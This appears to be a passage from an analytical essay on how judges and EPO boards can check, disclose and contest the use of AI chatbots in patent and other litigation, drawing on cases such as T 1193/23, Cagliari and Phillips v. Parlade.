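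A judge can also first ask whether the AI's answer matters to the case. In *T 0535/21* (2024), before the EPO Boards of Appeal, the German company SEW-Eurodrive wanted a patent on a power converter that used a microcontroller instead of a microprocessor. It gave the board an answer from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot stating that microprocessors were more complex and therefore potentially more prone to safety problems. The board said that this might be true but that the printout was not suitable evidence of it. Someone would have to check the statements against independent sources, and check whether the sources Copilot listed were suitable or even existed. The board did not make these checks, because SEW-Eurodrive's argument failed even if everything Copilot had written was correct.

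### Saurer against Rieter

The EPO Boards of Appeal's decision in *T 1193/23* (2025) depended on the meaning of a few words, so it is a good case for working through the steps. Rieter owned a patent on a method of safely starting and stopping the rotors in a yarn-spinning machine. Magnetic bearings hold each rotor, and a control system keeps it in position. Under the claim, the position control or the data connection to the motor "is checked" (*überprüft* in the German text). If the required values are not reached, the machine blocks the rotor from starting or stops it.

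Rieter's competitor Saurer relied on an earlier patent for a machine that monitored the air gap in the bearing while the rotor was running and switched off the motor if the gap passed a limit. If "checked" covered continuous monitoring, Rieter's claim might not be new, just as the lamp claim is not new if "sensor" covers a clock. Rieter replied that *überprüfen* meant a single check, unlike *überwachen* (to monitor), and that "position control" meant the equipment, not the process. It told the board that ChatGPT had confirmed these meanings.

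Rieter read the ChatGPT answers aloud at the hearing on 15 April 2025, some of them only in note form, and did not file them in writing. The board therefore disregarded their content. It added that a ChatGPT answer was irrelevant in itself, because what counts is how the skilled person understands the claim. The growing use of chatbots did not justify assuming that an answer necessarily reflected that understanding at the relevant time, because users do not know what data the chatbot was trained on and its answer can depend heavily on context and the exact wording of the question. Rieter could have used technical literature to show what the words meant in its field, but it filed none.

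The board interpreted the claim itself, found that the earlier patent already disclosed everything in it, and revoked Rieter's patent. The EPO's opposition division had previously upheld the patent in amended form, so Rieter's position was at least arguable.

The title of IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) goes further than the board did. The board's main point was that a chatbot's popularity does not prove its answer right. A party could still try to prove that a particular system is reliable on a particular question, although the remark that the answer was irrelevant in itself suggests that this board would be hard to persuade.

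The board in Rieter's case cited an earlier ruling on using AI to support an argument about claim interpretation, T 206/22, although Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* describes Rieter's case as the first. According to the law firm GJE, a party in the earlier appeal also relied on ChatGPT to interpret claim features, and the board dismissed its answers as irrelevant. GJE discusses the two rulings together and lists two further objections: a chatbot is not equivalent to the skilled person, who is a specialist in a well-defined field, and its answer may draw on documents published after the priority date, which is usually the cutoff date for prior art. These probably come from T 206/22, since the board in Rieter's case did not put them in those words.

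GJE concludes that the boards have not ruled out AI output altogether. But in all three appeals, the party that relied on a chatbot did not benefit from it.

### A provisional view and a narrow question

Suppose a judge in Rieter's case wanted to ask a chatbot about the word "checked". The judge would first read the patent and write down a provisional view, for example that "checked" includes repeated checks because the position control might fail after the first one. The note should weaken the anchoring effect of the AI's answer, because the judge would already have considered another answer. It would also let the judge see later whether the AI's answer changed their mind. If a party's brief contains the AI answer, the judge can still read the patent and write the note before reading the brief.

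Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about the AI's advice. Li and colleagues say this may reduce over-reliance, but they do not say by how much. Since a first answer may be only a guess, the note should include how confident the judge is and what evidence would change the answer.

SEW-Eurodrive's question to Copilot shows why the wording has to be narrow. The company asked whether a microcontroller provided greater *Sicherheit* than a microprocessor or whether they were the same. The German word can mean safety or security, and Copilot's answer mentioned real-time performance and standardisation as well as vulnerability to *Sicherheit* problems. The board complained that it was unclear in what sense the converter would be "safer". The question also left out the possibility that a microcontroller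 might be less safe.

Rieter seems to have asked ChatGPT about the difference between two German verbs, but the board had to decide whether a skilled person would think that "checked" in this claim excluded monitoring. It would be more useful to ask which paragraphs of the patent mention monitoring, and whether the patent anywhere describes monitoring as a form of checking. The judge can then read those paragraphs to see whether the answer is right.

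In the lamp case, the judge could ask the AI whether the garden-lamp patent describes any way of ignoring a brief change in light and, if so, on which page. The judge should not ask whether the invention was obvious, because that would be asking the AI to decide the case.

When a judge asks a narrow question, the AI may not mention a problem that the judge did not think to ask about. After the narrow questions, the judge can ask once what other passages in the documents might be relevant and use the reply as a list of passages to read.

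### Rewording and reversing the question

An AI answer that changes with the wording of the question is weak evidence. To test for this, the judge can ask, in separate new conversations, for the best argument that "checked" excludes monitoring and the best argument that it includes monitoring. If both are equally convincing, the AI's original conclusion deserves little weight, although either argument may point to a passage worth reading. The board could not have run this test on Rieter's ChatGPT answers because it had neither the exact questions nor the full replies.

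An LLM can also give different answers to the same question. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, explains that the output varies with a random starting number and with settings that control how the LLM chooses words. The authors are patent attorneys and used an LLM system to write the article. They ask how many runs would be enough and what should happen if the answers conflict.

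There is no agreed number of runs, but one is too few. Suppose an LLM calls the lamp obvious in 70 percent of runs and not obvious in the rest. A judge who asks once will probably get "obvious" and won't learn that the answer varies between runs. A judge who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one "not obvious". The judge should choose the number of runs in advance and keep every answer, because otherwise it would be easy to stop at the first one that confirms the provisional view.

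Asking the AI to explain its answer does not replace reversing the question. In the experiment where LLM explanations made no significant difference, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to justify whatever another AI model had predicted. That model's predictions were only 76 percent accurate for income and 62 percent for reoffending, so GPT-4 often had to justify a wrong one. They also told GPT-4 that the study aimed to increase people's trust in AI advice. The explanations did not help, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time with buttons to agree or disagree.

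More selective explanations did help. Li and colleagues built a system that used data from earlier participants to estimate how each piece of analysis would affect a person's decision, and showed only the pieces likely to improve it. In a second experiment, people who received this selection made significantly more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who received the analysis in other ways. They generally saw fewer but more informative pieces. A court could not easily copy this system, because it would need records of how judges had responded to similar arguments in cases where the right answer was known. The result does suggest that a judge should ask for the two or three most important passages rather than a full essay.

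### When several models agree

Some evidence from contract law suggests that an answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same however the judge asks and several LLMs give it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and LLMs to predict it. They could then check the predictions against the actual term.

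Ordinary people predicted the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did slightly better. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and the LLMs 88 percent. Models with different training kept giving the same answer even when the researchers varied the prompts. People seem to have disagreed more often, given their lower scores. The LLMs also did well when Arbel and Hoffman hid terms in more than 100 other contracts.

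These results are a serious argument for consulting LLMs. A judge filling a gap in a contract might otherwise rely on a personal sense of what is reasonable, and the models were better than experienced lawyers at recovering what the parties had agreed. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat the models' predictions as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest. They also think hiding part of a text could test interpretation in other fields, including patents.

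But the LLMs were right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, compared with almost always when the hidden term was commercially normal. They were still more accurate than people on the unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the contract's wording. Models that rely on the same expectations will tend to give the same answer even when the contract departs from those expectations.

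Suppose five LLMs each answer a claim construction question with two possible answers, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would agree on about a third of questions, and the answer they agreed on would almost never be wrong. If they had learned the same things from similar text and made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every question and be wrong on a fifth of them. Real models probably fall between these two cases, but a judge who sees five identical answers cannot tell where.

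Shared expectations could easily lead LLMs to misread a patent. Most words in a claim have their ordinary meaning, so the models may often be right, but a patent can use an ordinary word in its own way. Rieter might get the same answer from five LLMs, that checking happens once and monitoring is continuous. That answer could fairly describe how most people use the two verbs and still be wrong for a patent that treats monitoring as a kind of checking.

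A judge can test for this by asking the question once with the patent attached and once without. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract, the models became less accurate, as one would expect if they had been using its text. If an LLM gives the same reading of "checked" with and without Rieter's patent, it may be relying on general usage rather than the document. The reading could still be right, but the judge should not count it as an interpretation of this patent.

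A more thorough test would follow Arbel and Hoffman's method. Researchers could remove the definitions from patents that define their own terms, ask LLMs to interpret the claims, and compare the answers with the removed definitions. This would not measure how well the models interpret terms that a patent never defines, and disputes about those terms are more likely to reach a court.

### Tracing each statement to a document

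The most important step is to find the passage behind each statement and read the text around it. Rieter argued that its patent distinguished checking from monitoring, and cited paragraph 10, which refers to monitoring the position control. But paragraph 13 says that in all the cases described above, the machine checks whether a required value has been reached, so the patent uses "check" for what it has just called monitoring. A judge who read only paragraph 10 would have confirmed that Rieter's citation was accurate and missed the passage that undermined its argument.

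The judge has to read the description even if the claim seems clear. The IPKat's *First use of G 1/24 to broaden clear claim language (T 1849/23)* (2025) reports that the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal requires boards to consult the description and drawings whenever they interpret a claim to assess patentability. In T 1849/23, a board then used the description to interpret otherwise clear wording more broadly. Under this rule, an AI answer based only on the claim is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

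Some statements in an AI answer cannot be checked against a single passage, such as a claim that every lamp designer knew how to add a short delay. The judge can look for a handbook from the time, ask an expert, or see whether the other side accepts the statement. The board in Rieter's case relied on such an admission. The earlier patent did not mention that spinning machines have many rotors, but Rieter accepted that this was usual.

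A judge can also interpret a claim by reasoning from the claim itself. An EPO case-law digest includes a ruling that a board does not need documentary evidence to adopt a particular interpretation. In Rieter's case, the board pointed out that the claim covered stopping a rotor that was already running. That makes technical sense only if the machine checks repeatedly, because with a single successful check the rotor would keep running even if the position control later failed. Anyone can follow and criticise this argument, but they have to take ChatGPT's opinion on the two verbs on trust.

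An AI system's account of its own reasoning does not count as a source. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, and may give users unjustified confidence. Whether the patent supports a statement matters more to a court than how the LLM arrived at it.

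Confidence ratings do not replace tracing either, because all three chatbots that John and colleagues tested sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. A display of uncertainty would be more useful if it showed the judge the source of the doubt, such as a conflict between two paragraphs. One paper in Sun's thesis tries to explain uncertainty this way for automated fact-checking.

Tracing an AI answer to its source takes minutes in a four-page patent but could take days in a case with three hundred exhibits. Tools that highlight the relevant passage can save time, as they did for the law students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment. Training may also help judges catch more wrong answers, but the JudgeGPT trial did not measure whether its course did so.

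### Removing later knowledge

The judge in the lamp case has to decide what was obvious in 2009, but an LLM has learned from text written long afterwards. If a remedy for headlight glare became common in 2015, the LLM might correctly say that every designer knows it, but that would not show that it was obvious in 2009.

Telling the LLM to ignore everything after 2009 is unlikely to be enough. Hogan Lovells doubts that a user can effectively cut off an LLM's knowledge at a given date. Gierse and colleagues suggest using an archived model that was available before the priority date, such as Meta's Llama 2 for a patent application filed in September 2023 or later. This would exclude later documents, but the training data would still be unknown and the answers would still be sensitive to wording. It also cannot help with most patents now in court, because they are older than any useful LLM. The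 EPO granted Rieter's patent, for example, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

A more practical method is to cross out every statement in the AI's answer that has no support from before the relevant date. For the lamp, the judge would keep a remedy described in a 2006 handbook and remove one that appears only in a 2015 article. An expert can also testify about what designers knew in 2009. The judge then considers whether the remaining statements support the conclusion.

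Hindsight can also enter through the question. If the judge asks how to stop headlights from switching off a bicycle lamp with a light sensor, the question already contains the main idea of the invention. The EPO's usual test for inventive step, the problem-solution approach, is designed to avoid this. The examiner or board identifies the closest prior art, works out how the invention differs from it, and defines the technical problem that the difference solves, without hinting at the solution. They then decide whether the solution was obvious. If the closest prior art is the hand-switched lamp, a fairer question would be how to make sure that a bicycle lamp is on whenever the rider needs it.

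Gierse and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that even a neutral problem is written by someone who has seen the invention, so the LLM has to answer a question that nobody had asked at the time. This criticism is fair, but it is a reason to be cautious about human experts too, since they also receive their questions after the invention is known.

The step could change for future patents. If LLMs become a standard tool in an engineering field, courts might assume that the skilled person would have used one. What an LLM could produce before the priority date would then be relevant to obviousness, even if it were a poor guide to what human designers knew. Gierse and colleagues point out that someone would have to decide who runs the model, what questions to ask and how often it must find the solution. They report that the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person did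 not yet routinely use generative AI.

### Putting the point to the parties and deciding

A generalist judge may follow every step so far and still misunderstand the technology, for example by mistaking the garden lamp's capacitor for a delay. The parties' experts are the most likely to notice the mistake.

The judge can ask both sides a specific question, such as whether the capacitor on page three would stop a passing headlight from switching off the lamp, and give them a week or two to respond. At a hearing, the same question might take only a few minutes. Asking the parties is most important when the AI has suggested something that neither side argued. Just Patent Law's *T 0177/22* (2024) quotes an EPO board as saying that it may adopt its own interpretation of a claim and is not limited to the parties' interpretations. Without a warning, the losing party might first learn of the new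 interpretation from the decision.

In Rieter's appeal, the board sent both companies a preliminary opinion before the hearing. At the hearing, the opponent, Saurer, which had a strong interest in finding the weakness in Rieter's argument, drew attention to paragraph 13 of the patent, and that passage helped to decide the case. The method is less reliable when one side has no lawyer or cannot afford an expert, and a party's silence does not prove that the AI was right.

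The judge then decides and writes the reasons. The judge can test them by deleting every statement that depends only on the AI and checking whether the rest still support the result. The board's decision against Rieter passes easily, because it rests on the wording of the claim, the description and the earlier patent. A judgment that the lamp was obvious would fail if its finding on the delay was supported only by the AI's description of the garden-lamp patent.

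Finally, the judge should compare the decision with the provisional view from the first step. If the two differ, the judge should be able to name the passage, evidence or argument that changed the judge's view. If the only explanation is that the AI disagreed, the judge does not yet have a good reason to abandon the original view and may need to hear from an expert before deciding.

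## Disclosing, contesting and reviewing a judge's use of AI

Suppose the judge in the lamp case adopts an AI answer without these checks. The judgment revokes the patent as obvious, partly because the garden-lamp patent supposedly describes a short delay. The patent owner's lawyer rereads the four pages, finds no delay and suspects that the judge used a chatbot. The owner can ask what the judge used, request a chance to respond, appeal, file a complaint or sue the judge. Evidence that the judgment is wrong will help with most of these options more than evidence that AI wrote it.

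| Route | What the losing party has to show | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A rule that entitles the parties to know | Information about how the judge used AI |
| Request to respond | The decision relies on material the parties had no chance to address | A chance to correct the mistake |
| Appeal | An error that affected the result | A different decision or a new hearing |
| Complaint | Misconduct, which is more than a wrong decision | Discipline of the judge, while the judgment stands |
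| Civil suit against an American judge | The act was not judicial, or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction | Damages, but almost never in practice |

### Whether the judge has to disclose AI use

American courts generally refuse to let parties question judges about how they reached a decision, so a party cannot demand the judge's chat history as it could demand the data behind an expert's report. It needs a rule that requires disclosure, but several of the main rules on judges' own AI use let the judge decide whether to disclose.

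In July 2025, the US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI, which Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts, described in a letter to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance warns judges and their staff against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they verify its output. It also advises them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has still followed the guidance.

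New York's state courts adopted an interim AI policy for judges and staff in October 2025. It limits them to approved tools, requires training, and forbids them from putting confidential information into systems the courts do not control. The confidentiality rule could reassure a company whose trade secrets are in the court file, but the policy does little to help a party learn whether a chatbot supplied a finding.

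Brazil's National Council of Justice does more to create the record that a losing party would need. Its Resolution 615 of 2025 sorts courts' AI uses by risk and bans some, such as predicting crimes from people's personality traits. It classes tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to the facts of a case as high-risk, and tools that help a judge draft as low-risk if the judge supervises them and settles the final text. Judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record any use of it, for monitoring and possible audit.

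Drafting may be hard to separate from deciding. If a Brazilian judge asked for a draft on the lamp and the draft included the false statement about the delay, a low-risk drafting tool would in effect have assessed the evidence. The automatic record would at least show that the judge had used AI, though a party might have trouble accessing that record.

Italy regulates judges' use of AI in Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025. Article 15, quoted in Famiglia Cristiana's *Intelligenza artificiale in Cassazione, che cosa c’è e non c’è nella sperimentazione*, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It does not give the parties a right to know what a judge asked a chatbot or specify what happens to a judgment if the judge delegated one of these decisions.

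Italy's judicial council, the Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), states in its *Raccomandazioni sull’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale nell’amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) that AI is compatible with judging only if people can verify and contest its output and the parties have equal access to information. A losing party could cite this recommendation when asking for disclosure, but it is a weaker basis than a statutory right.

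In July 2026 the council allowed judges to use Microsoft's Copilot on case documents for the first time. NT+ Diritto's *Regolare osservando* lists five conditions, including keeping documents inside the justice ministry's own system and writing prompts that confine answers to the case file. Human supervision must also be "blocking", meaning that a structured workflow cannot continue until someone explicitly approves the output. The council made this change after a technical survey documented one case of Copilot inventing something.

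Italy's Supreme Court, the Court of Cassation, has tried a similar arrangement in tax cases. For two months, a Copilot tool summarised the subject, procedural history and arguments of each appeal from the documents uploaded to it. Famiglia Cristiana reports that a judge compared each summary with the original file before entering the summary by hand into the court's platform, which the tool could not access. The comparison should catch omission errors as well as false statements if the judge actually reads the file.

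The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems for purely administrative tasks are not included. Article 14's oversight duties, which cover automation bias, apply only to high-risk systems. How the Act would treat a general chatbot that a judge uses privately is less clear, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

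These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them through an amending law described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 of the Act may eventually be more useful to a losing party. It entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect on courts before that date.

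### Rules that bind only the lawyers

Many rules about AI in court impose duties on lawyers but not on judges. In April 2026, a court in Rovigo, in northern Italy, found that a lawyer's brief contained a chatbot's offer to continue drafting. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *E se le future sentenze le scrivesse l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that the judge told the lawyer to check filings more carefully and said the lawyer remained responsible for them. An administrative court in Lombardy had held in October 2025 that lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign, regardless of who or what drafted it.

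Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence also would not cover judges' private research. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, and would hold that evidence to the reliability standard for experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Because the remaining stages include the Supreme Court and Congress, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It could help the patent owner exclude the competitor's AI-generated claim table, but it would not help the owner find out what the judge asked a chatbot.

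### A chance to respond

A party that cannot get disclosure may still have a right to comment on whatever the judge relied on. Under the agreement that created the Unified Patent Court, the court may decide the merits only on grounds, facts and evidence that the parties have had an opportunity to comment on. The European Patent Convention has a similar rule. A party that loses before the European Patent Office's boards can petition for review if a board fundamentally violated its right to be heard, though such petitions rarely succeed.

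These rights help most when the AI system adds something that isn't in the file. If the judgment states that lamp designers in 2009 routinely used delay circuits, and the file contains nothing to that effect, the patent owner can object that it never had a chance to answer. It doesn't need to prove where the statement came from. The false statement about the garden-lamp patent is harder to attack on this ground, because that patent was in the file and both sides could discuss it. A court would probably treat the mistake as an ordinary misreading.

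American judges work under comparable rules, though these were not written with chatbots in mind. A federal judge who wants written advice on the law from a disinterested expert must first notify the parties and then let them respond to the advice. The American Bar Association's model code, on which many states base their rules for judges, forbids judges to investigate facts independently, including online. Asking a chatbot what designers knew in 2009 looks much more like an independent investigation than asking it to summarise an exhibit, which probably isn't one.

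After the judgment, a party's quickest remedy may be to show the judge the mistake. In an American federal court, a party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter the judgment. The judges who withdrew their orders in July 2025 did so after lawyers pointed out the errors. The patent owner could attach the garden-lamp patent and ask where it describes the delay, without mentioning AI. If the judge cannot identify a passage, the owner has a strong point for appeal.

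### Proving delegation: the Cagliari ruling

In a 2026 Italian case, the losing party could prove that AI had helped to write the judgment. L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* quotes a passage in Italian from the civil judgment, issued in Oristano, Sardinia, which reads roughly: "Perfect. I'll construct the reasoning paragraph for you in the style of a judgment." The losing company appealed, alleging a clear abuse.

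The Cagliari Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. It accepted that the text showed an interaction with a chatbot, but held that this did not prove that the judge had delegated the interpretation of the law or the assessment of the evidence. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* gives a longer version of the chatbot's sentence, which includes an assurance that the text would be consistent with "the approach you want to adopt". This somewhat supports the court's conclusion, since it suggests that the user had already chosen a direction. But chatbots routinely write such phrases, and this one does not show who had weighed the evidence.

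The ruling makes delegation to a chatbot very hard to prove. A losing party can expect to find little more than a stray sentence, and in Cagliari that was not enough. The reports of the case do not mention the court examining the judge's prompts or the rest of the conversation. They also do not make clear what evidence would have been enough, whether the company could have demanded the conversation, or how much of the reasoning came from the chatbot.

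Reports differ on some facts of the case. L'Unione Sarda attributes the judgment to the Oristano tribunal, while TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* attributes it to a justice of the peace, who hears minor civil cases. Dire calls the appeal court's ruling a July order, a form of ruling that Italian courts often use for procedural decisions. TVN24, citing the newspaper Il Messaggero, reports that the company has taken the case to the Court of Cassation.

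That court has so far taken no position on whether judges may use AI. In another dispute, from Catania, the losing parties asked for its joint chambers to rule on the dangers of using AI to prepare judgments. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* reports that the court postponed the case on 28 October 2026 to hear two related appeals together. It did not find that any judge had used AI.

Chatbot text left in a judgment can indicate how well the judgment was checked, even if the chatbot was used only for editing. In February 2026 a tax court in Palermo issued a judgment containing a chatbot's announcement that it had removed duplications and that the text was ready to insert. The announcement appears to describe editing, not legal reasoning. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* argues that the announcement proves nobody reread the text, and connects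 the case to automation bias.

Domani's point fairly answers the Cagliari court. A judge can decide a case carefully and then paste in the reasons carelessly, so the fragment does not prove that the judge delegated the decision. But a judge who missed a sentence that obviously did not belong in a judgment would probably also have missed a false statement about a circuit. An appellant should therefore check every factual statement around the fragment and base the appeal on any that are false.

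AI use might be a better ground of appeal if the judge had relied on it to overrule a court-appointed expert. In July 2026 a court in Trani, ruling on disability benefits, said that an AI system could not replace its medical expert. NT+ Diritto's *Il giudizio medico-legale resta prerogativa intrinsecamente umana, insuscettibile di sostituzione algoritmica* points out that this was a remark in passing, since nobody in the case appeared to have used AI. A party in a patent case could make the same argument, but no court would have to follow it.

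A losing party may not get immediate relief even when the judgment contains obvious mistakes. In a contract case from Patti, in Sicily, the trial judge had copied passages from a website and cited two rulings on unrelated subjects, one of them with the wrong date. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sentenze scritte con l’aiuto dell’intelligenza artificiale, il pugno duro di Cassazione* (2026) reports that the Messina Court of Appeal refused in January to suspend the judgment because the criticisms needed a full examination. It is not certain that AI caused these errors. A company found to infringe a patent could likewise have to stop selling its product while it waits for the appeal.

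### What the appeal court looks at afresh

In the United States, an appeal court's willingness to correct an AI-induced error depends largely on whether the error is one of law or fact. Appeal judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they overturn a trial judge's factual finding only if it is "clearly erroneous", meaning they are firmly convinced that it is a mistake. If the trial judge chose between two reasonable views of the evidence, that choice stands even if the appeal judges would have chosen differently.

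The Federal Circuit mostly reviews claim construction afresh, which helps a losing party. If the trial judge interpreted "sensor" using only the patent and its examination file, the Federal Circuit reads those documents and reaches its own conclusion, regardless of whether a chatbot or an expert misled the judge. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Teva* in 2015, however, it has had to defer to factual findings based on other evidence, such as what engineers understood the word to mean. An AI answer that influenced such a finding is therefore harder to challenge on appeal.

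Whether an invention is obvious is a question of law, but the answer depends on factual findings about the prior art and the skilled person. When a jury or the patent office's board made those findings, the Federal Circuit asks only whether substantial evidence supports them.

Three possible AI errors in the lamp case show how much this matters:

| Statement adopted from AI | Kind of question | Chance of correction on appeal |
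|---|---|---|
| "Sensor", as the patent uses it, includes a clock | Law, if based only on the patent and its file | Good, because the appeal judges decide for themselves |
| The garden-lamp patent describes a delay | Fact | Good, because the document contradicts it |
| Designers in 2009 knew how to deal with headlight glare | Fact | Poor, if one side's expert said the same |

The last error is the most worrying. Suppose the competitor's expert testified that designers knew a remedy, the patent owner's expert denied it, and the judge could reasonably believe either. If the judge believed the competitor's expert only because a chatbot agreed with him, the testimony would still support the finding, and the judgment could cite it without mentioning the chatbot. The patent owner would probably lose the appeal and might never suspect that AI had affected the case.

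Proof that a judge used AI might not reduce the deference that appeal courts give to the judge's findings. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), an employment discrimination case, the Supreme Court considered findings that a trial judge had based largely on a draft from the winning side's lawyer. The Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings were still the judge's own and that appeal judges could overturn them only for clear error. An appeal court could easily treat findings based on a chatbot's draft the same way.

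The patent owner could reply that the other side in *Bessemer City* had seen the proposed findings and answered them at length, while nobody outside the judge's chambers saw the chatbot's draft. This seems a good reason to treat the cases differently, although a court might prefer correcting particular mistakes to applying a stricter standard to everything a judge wrote with AI.

Omission errors are also hard to correct on appeal, because appeal courts usually consider only the evidence and arguments that the parties put before the trial court. If the judge's AI summary left out exhibit 212, the Japanese application, the competitor can raise it on appeal only if its lawyers relied on it at trial. An exhibit that was filed with three hundred others and that nobody discussed is unlikely to change the outcome. Lawyers who suspect that a judge uses AI summaries therefore have a reason to name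 their most important documents in the brief and at the hearing.

### Complaints and lawsuits against the judge

A complaint against a judge asks for discipline and normally leaves the judgment in force. Anyone can file one in the US federal courts, but the chief judge who receives it can dismiss it if it is directly related to the merits of a decision. A complaint that the judge misread the garden-lamp patent would therefore fail. A complaint that the judge put confidential source code into a public chatbot, against the court's policy, would have a better chance because it concerns the judge's conduct.

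Italian law also distinguishes bad practice from a disciplinary offence. Sanlorenzo explains in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale* that a 2006 statute lists the offences for which a judge can be disciplined. Breaking an ethical rule is not enough unless the law expressly makes it an offence. Anyone complaining about a judge's misuse of AI must therefore fit it into an existing offence. Il Fatto Quotidiano nevertheless reports that the Court of Cassation and the CSM are becoming stricter with judges who copy AI output without checking it.

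Some Italian lawyers think the courts are still easier on judges than on them. According to Dire, Giampaolo Di Marco, secretary general of the lawyers' association ANF, called the Cagliari ruling blatantly contradictory because courts had ordered lawyers to pay for similar carelessness. The consequences need not be identical, since a lawyer's filing and a judge's decision have different legal effects. But a mistake in a judgment can do more harm than one in a brief, which is a reason to expect judges to check their work at least as carefully as lawyers do.

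Suing an American judge for damages has almost no chance of success. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada state judge Mari Parlade over rulings in a family case. He alleged that she had relied wholly on AI, and argued that her rulings were therefore not judicial acts and that she had acted without jurisdiction. In August 2026 Gloria Navarro, a federal judge, permanently dismissed the suit in *Phillips v. Parlade*.

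American judges have absolute immunity from such suits, even for mistaken or malicious decisions, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the test that Navarro applied. A court considers whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether that dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and Phillips cited no authority showing that relying on AI removes a judge's jurisdiction.

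Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether a judge may delegate a decision to AI, or whether Parlade's rulings were correct. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports law professor Eugene Volokh's view that a litigant could still appeal, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint.

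The case was poorly suited to a broader ruling. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), it was at least Phillips's tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and none had succeeded. Other federal judges do not have to follow Navarro's decision. But a stronger plaintiff would probably lose too, because the test depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not how much thought the judge gave it.

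### Why public acceptance is weak evidence of checking

Public confidence may not show that a court's safeguards work, since people may accept an AI-assisted judgment simply because a judge has approved it, whether or not the judge has checked anything. A court may still be tempted to rely on that confidence because few losing parties will ever prove what a judge did with an AI answer.

Italy's compulsory approval step, for example, could reassure litigants in this way. It would record that the judge had approved the statement about the garden-lamp patent, even if the judge had never opened the patent.
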